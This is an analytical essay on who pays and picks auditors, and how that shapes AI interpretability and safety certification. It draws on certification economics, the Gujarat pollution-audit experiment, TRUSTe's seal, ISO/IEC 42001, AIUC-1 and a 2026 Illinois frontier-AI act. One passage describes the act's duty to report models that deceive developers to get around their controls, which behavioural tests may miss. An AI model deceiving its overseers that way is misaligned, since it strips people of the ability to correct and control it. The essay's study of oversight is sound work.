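Schnurr proposes that a high-risk system should normally be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task or an existing technical system, whichever is more accurate. This would widen the gap between accuracy, which the Act rewards, and interpretability, which it leaves vague, because interpretability would have no comparable threshold. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that a provider would then put its effort into improving accuracy and only write about interpretability.

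Cost also favours instructions. Suppose the provider with a turnover of €1 billion can write adequate instructions for €50,000 or develop and test faithful explanations for €2 million. Even if every fine were the maximum €30 million, faithful explanations would be worth the extra €1.95 million only if they lowered the chance of a fine by at least 6.5 percentage points. If a harmonised standard accepts instructions alone, the chance is already close to zero, so explanations could not lower it that much.

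Deployers could still create some demand. A bank that must explain refusals to applicants under Article 86 or data protection law may want its supplier to provide the reasons, as American lenders do. It can require this in the contract and choose another supplier if the first refuses. But unless someone tests the reasons, the bank will have as little motive as American lenders to pay extra for faithful ones.

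Under the current wording, most providers will probably comply by supplying instructions for use, and demand for faithful explanations will come mainly from uses where deployers must give reasons to the people they refuse. The committee could change this in the final version of prEN 18229-2 by requiring tests of whether the reasons given for high-stakes decisions are faithful.

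## Auditors paid by the firms they audit, and the new audits of AI companies

Even if a law or standard required tests of whether explanations are faithful, the results would depend on who ran the tests. In most markets, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news risks losing a customer. Economists have worked out when such an auditor would tell the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they also changed how auditors were hired and paid, and measured the effects. Under most of the new schemes for auditing AI companies, the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

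### Why a certifier may reveal little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether a product passes a minimal standard. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and inspections cost nothing. If the certifier publishes each product's exact quality, its most profitable fee is ¼. At that price, only sellers with quality above ½ buy a certificate, so the certifier earns an average of ⅛ per seller.

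Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays, and buyers assume that a product without one is worthless. A certified product is worth ½ on average, so every seller will pay up to ½ for the certificate. The certifier earns four times as much, and buyers learn nothing about the products.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that his result for a single certifier applies only where certificates change who gets the gains from trade, not how large those gains are, and where the certifier charges the same fee whatever the certificate says. If the certifier can charge more for a better certificate, full disclosure can maximise its profit.

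Sellers in these models know their own quality, but the developer of a large neural network may not. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2022) studied sellers who learn their quality only from the certifier. The certifier earns the most by offering a precise test at a fee that only some sellers pay. Sellers with bad results can then hide them, because buyers cannot tell these sellers from those who never took the test. A less precise test can leave buyers better informed because more sellers take it and disclose the result. Buyers could therefore learn less from a demanding voluntary test of interpretability than from a simpler one.

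### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

A certifier may also lie. In January 2002, the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) uses this example and examines when the fear of losing future business would stop a certifier from taking bribes.

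In his model, one seller arrives in each period, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose each period is a year, inspections are free and the certifier charges a fee p for an honest certificate. Sellers with quality below 2p do not buy one and earn p by selling uncertified. A false certificate for the top quality would let them sell at a price of 1, so they would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. If the certifier accepts, buyers discover the lie when they use the product and never trust it again. The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much as the bribe:

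p(1 − 2p) / i ≥ 1 − p,

where p(1 − 2p) is its average annual profit and i is the annual interest rate it uses to value future income. At the most profitable fee, ¼, the bribe is six times the annual profit, and the certifier stays honest if i is below about 16.7 percent. Raising the fee to 0.29 lowers its profit slightly but lowers the bribe by more, so honesty survives up to about 17.2 percent. Honest certification may therefore require a fee even higher than a monopolist would normally choose.

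If two certifiers shared the business equally at a fee of ¼, each would have half as much to lose, and the limit would fall to 8.3 percent. Strausz concludes that certification is easier to keep honest with a single large certifier. So competition may make certificates more informative, as Lizzeri found, but also make each certifier easier to bribe.

For interpretability, the weakest assumption is that buyers discover every lie. If they discovered only one false certificate in ten, the certifier would have a tenth as much to lose, and the limit would be about 1.7 percent. If they never discovered any, reputation would give the certifier no reason to be honest. A clean record would not prove much either, because, as *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes, sellers have no reason to offer a bribe for a certificate that reveals nothing.

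### Should buyers pay instead?

Stahl and Strausz find that a market is usually more transparent when sellers, rather than buyers, pay the certifier. Suppose one developer in four has a product that costs 8 to make and is worth 14 to a buyer, while the others have products that cost nothing to make and are worth 4. Without certification, a buyer would pay at most the average value, 6.5. That is less than the 8 it costs to make the better product, so nobody would make it.

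If developers pay for certification, those with the better product will pay up to 6 for a certificate and charge 14 for the product. Buyers then know that any product without a certificate is worth only 4, even though nobody has inspected it.

If buyers pay for certification, a developer with the poor product can charge 14 and hope that the buyer doesn't check. If buyers always checked, no developer would try this, and checking would waste money. So buyers check only some of the time, and some of them overpay. The certifier earns most when buyers are unsure, so it sets its fee to keep them unsure.

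This is a good argument for letting developers ask for certification, but not for letting them choose a lenient certifier. Stahl and Strausz assume certifiers tell the truth. They consider bribery a primary concern but leave it out, partly because a seller with a poor product would want to bribe the certifier no matter who paid the fee. They also find that having buyers pay may be better for society if a subsidy keeps the fee below the cost of certification.

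### A seal that untrustworthy websites bought

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal to display to visitors. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), which Anderson and Fuloria cited against TRUSTe, compared sites with and without the seal among about 529,000 of the most popular websites.

Edelman judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested them automatically. SiteAdvisor gave a different email address to each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Ordinary visitors could not easily have discovered the unwanted email or the spyware before it affected them.

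| | Sites tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with web forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

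The seal also seems to have become less reliable. Of the sites certified in January 2000, 1.8 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of those certified in January 2006. Edelman suggests that trustworthy early members gave the seal a good reputation that less trustworthy sites later benefited from. However, he judged the older members by their recent behaviour because he had no tests from 2000.

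TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe did not promise. A site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still send someone hundreds of emails a week. But visitors seemed to treat the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and buyers could similarly mistake a certificate that covers an AI company's paperwork for evidence that someone understands its models. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he was not fully independent of the company.

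TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants reported about themselves. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified but examined them more closely. Its members did better, although there were too few to draw a firm conclusion. Its checks caused a backlog, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Sites could get TRUSTe's seal more easily, and visitors had little reason to know the difference.

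### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, had to have its teams recertified every two years, and could lose its right to work if it filed inaccurate reports. Even so, factories, auditors and the state regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which in most cases was less than the cost of taking the required samples and analysing them properly.

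Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. They used all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in the new system for two years. It made four changes:

1. Researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
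3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had colleges check some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

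| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories they audited under the new system, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives and not just from selecting better auditors.

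About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Accurate audits helped because the regulator was prepared to act on them. It used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for very large violations, which fits the concentration of the reduction among the dirtiest factories.

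Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each separately. But reported pollution in the new system rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Random assignment probably also mattered, because without it a factory could still have looked for a lenient auditor.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software to choose them. Factories now pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research centre with which the economists are affiliated. A company can therefore pay for its own audit without gaining influence over the result, as long as it chooses neither the auditor nor the fee.

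### Certificates that AI companies can buy

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for a system, how the organisation assesses risks and what it tells users. ISO, which helped write the standard, does not issue the certificates. Profit-making firms, including the big accounting companies, sell certification, as Asseyer and Weksler note of ISO's older quality standard. An AI company chooses a certifier, pays it and shows it policies, records and staff. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, but unlike the colleges in Gujarat, they do not repeat a fixed share of the audits.

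The standard lists transparency and explainability in an annex, among objectives that an organisation might choose. A certifier can check that a company has a process for pursuing its chosen objectives, but does not have to test whether an explanation is faithful. Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025. A company that had never studied its models' internals could earn the same certificate, so it does not reward Anthropic for its interpretability research.

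AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The seller of an agent pays for an outside audit and for repeated tests designed to make the agent misbehave, for example by leaking data or inventing facts. Passing helps the seller get insurance against such failures. The tests mainly cover how the agent behaves, not why.

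The insurance partly corrects the problem of sellers paying their auditors. An insurer that accepts a careless audit may have to pay for failures the audit missed, so it has a reason to check the auditor's work. TRUSTe had no such reason, since its terms told visitors not to rely on the seal. The incentive works only if whoever sets the standard or approves the auditors bears some of the losses, and it applies only to losses the policy covers. An insurer loses nothing when an agent gives a false reason for a correct decision, unless the person given that reason can make a claim.

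### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and a government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the results.

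Such a regulator could require whatever access it needed, including to a model's internals. It would study interpretability if that were the cheapest way to meet the government's target, or if the target itself concerned interpretability. But the AI company would still pick and pay its regulator, which encourages the forum shopping that weakened security certificates. The proposal relies on the government to notice when a regulator is too lenient. This is feasible if the target is a rate of common accidents, but if the target is the risk of a rare disaster, a lenient regulator could keep its licence for years.

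Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm. This protection would give developers a reason to seek certification even if customers did not care about it. But it would also weaken their legal incentive to prevent harm, so the public could be worse off if the certifiers were lenient.

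### The Illinois audits

Illinois went further in July 2026 by making audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the main difference from the laws in California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results.

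These rules prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. Factories in Gujarat could also switch auditors under the old system. The Act does not require a second team to repeat any of the auditor's work, and the auditor does not need a state licence. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but audits of frontier AI are too new for many such standards to exist.

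The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may make redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but must describe and justify them as far as it safely can.

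The audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's duties, including its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. As in California and New York, the framework does not have to cover interpretability. If a developer promises in its framework to examine each model's internals before release, the auditor should check that it did. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to leave the promise out, so that the auditor would have no such commitment to check.

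Another part of the Act gives developers a better reason to look inside their models. They must report it within 72 hours if a model, outside a test, deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behavioural tests alone may miss such deception. But like other disclosure duties, this one could also discourage developers from looking for it.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The higher penalty is only 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer the audits cover. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Act, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

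| | Gujarat experiment | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Clark and Hadfield's proposal | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company | The seller of the agent | The AI company, from those with a licence | The developer |
| Who pays | Central pool | The company | The seller of the agent | The AI company | The developer |
| Access | Factory site and samples | Policies, records and staff | The agent's behaviour, with supporting documents | Whatever the regulator requires | Necessary materials, with limits on copying |
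| Check on the auditor | 20% of readings repeated | Accreditation | Insurer's interest in avoiding claims | Government can withdraw the licence | No repeat audits |
| Reward for accuracy | Bonus in the second year | None | Fewer claims for the insurer | Keeping the licence | None |
| Interpretability | Not relevant | Optional objective | Not a main test | Only if it serves the government's target | Only if the developer's framework includes it |

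None of the AI schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them for accuracy. AIUC-1 comes closest to rewarding accuracy because someone loses money when an audit misses a fault. The Illinois scheme has the advantage of covering developers that would never volunteer and making them publish the result.

### What a Gujarat-style audit of AI would need

Illinois could copy the first two reforms fairly easily by collecting a fixed fee from each developer and assigning an auditor from an approved list. There are few large frontier developers, so a random draw each year would give each auditor little time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex industries, where starting with a new client is expensive.

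Rechecking an audit is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where both teams could measure the same chemical with the same equipment, so a large difference suggested that the auditor had not done the work. Two honest teams might examine the same model's internals and reach different conclusions. The state could instead test auditors by slipping models with planted faults into their ordinary work. This resembles a theoretical contract by David Rahman, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, in which an employer secretly changes something the monitor is supposed to notice and pays the monitor according to whether it reports the change.

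The penalty for missing such a fault would have to be large if checks were rare. Suppose a careful audit costs $2 million and a superficial one $500,000. If checks expose one superficial audit in five, the auditor must stand to lose at least $7.5 million when caught, or it will save money on average by doing superficial audits. The loss might come from a fine or exclusion from future work. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor risks its reputation, but no official check would expose a superficial audit.

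### Pricing a risk that nobody understands

A common objection to all these schemes is that insurers and auditors cannot price risks they do not understand. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but severe AI failures are rare and the models change every few months. If an insurer has covered 100 similar AI systems for a year without a serious claim, the annual chance of one could still be anywhere from almost zero to about 3 percent for each system. If a serious failure would cost $50 million, a fair premium for each system could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $1.5 million a year.

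A discount for interpretability would be even harder to work out. If interpretability halved the chance of a serious failure from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, it would be worth $250,000 a year to the insurer. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in its claims, the insurer would need about 4,700 systems with interpretability and 4,700 without, each covered for a year. The systems would probably be obsolete before the insurer had enough data.

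Supporters of audits reply that demand would lead to better methods. Fire insurers faced a similar problem with electricity in the 1890s and helped pay for a testing laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories. Its engineers could test a wire without waiting for enough data from house fires. An AI insurer could likewise pay for tests of particular faults, and the results from Gujarat suggest that auditors put more effort into accuracy when they are paid to be accurate.

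The reply is persuasive for faults that somebody can eventually confirm. Electrical fires were visible, so engineers could learn which tests predicted them. In Gujarat, the instruments already existed, and the reform mainly got auditors to use them. Neither case shows that payment would lead anyone to develop a method for judging whether an explanation is faithful. An auditor that developed one would also have to pay for all the research, and its competitors could copy the method once it was known. A central pool could fund such research and share the results with every auditor.

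The size of the audit market also matters. If ten frontier developers each paid $2 million for an annual audit, auditors would receive $20 million a year in total and spend most of it on the audits. By comparison, Goodfire raised $150 million in a single round. Insurance for the many businesses that use AI could bring in far more than audits, but most of those businesses want protection from leaked data and wrong answers, which an insurer can test for without looking inside the model.
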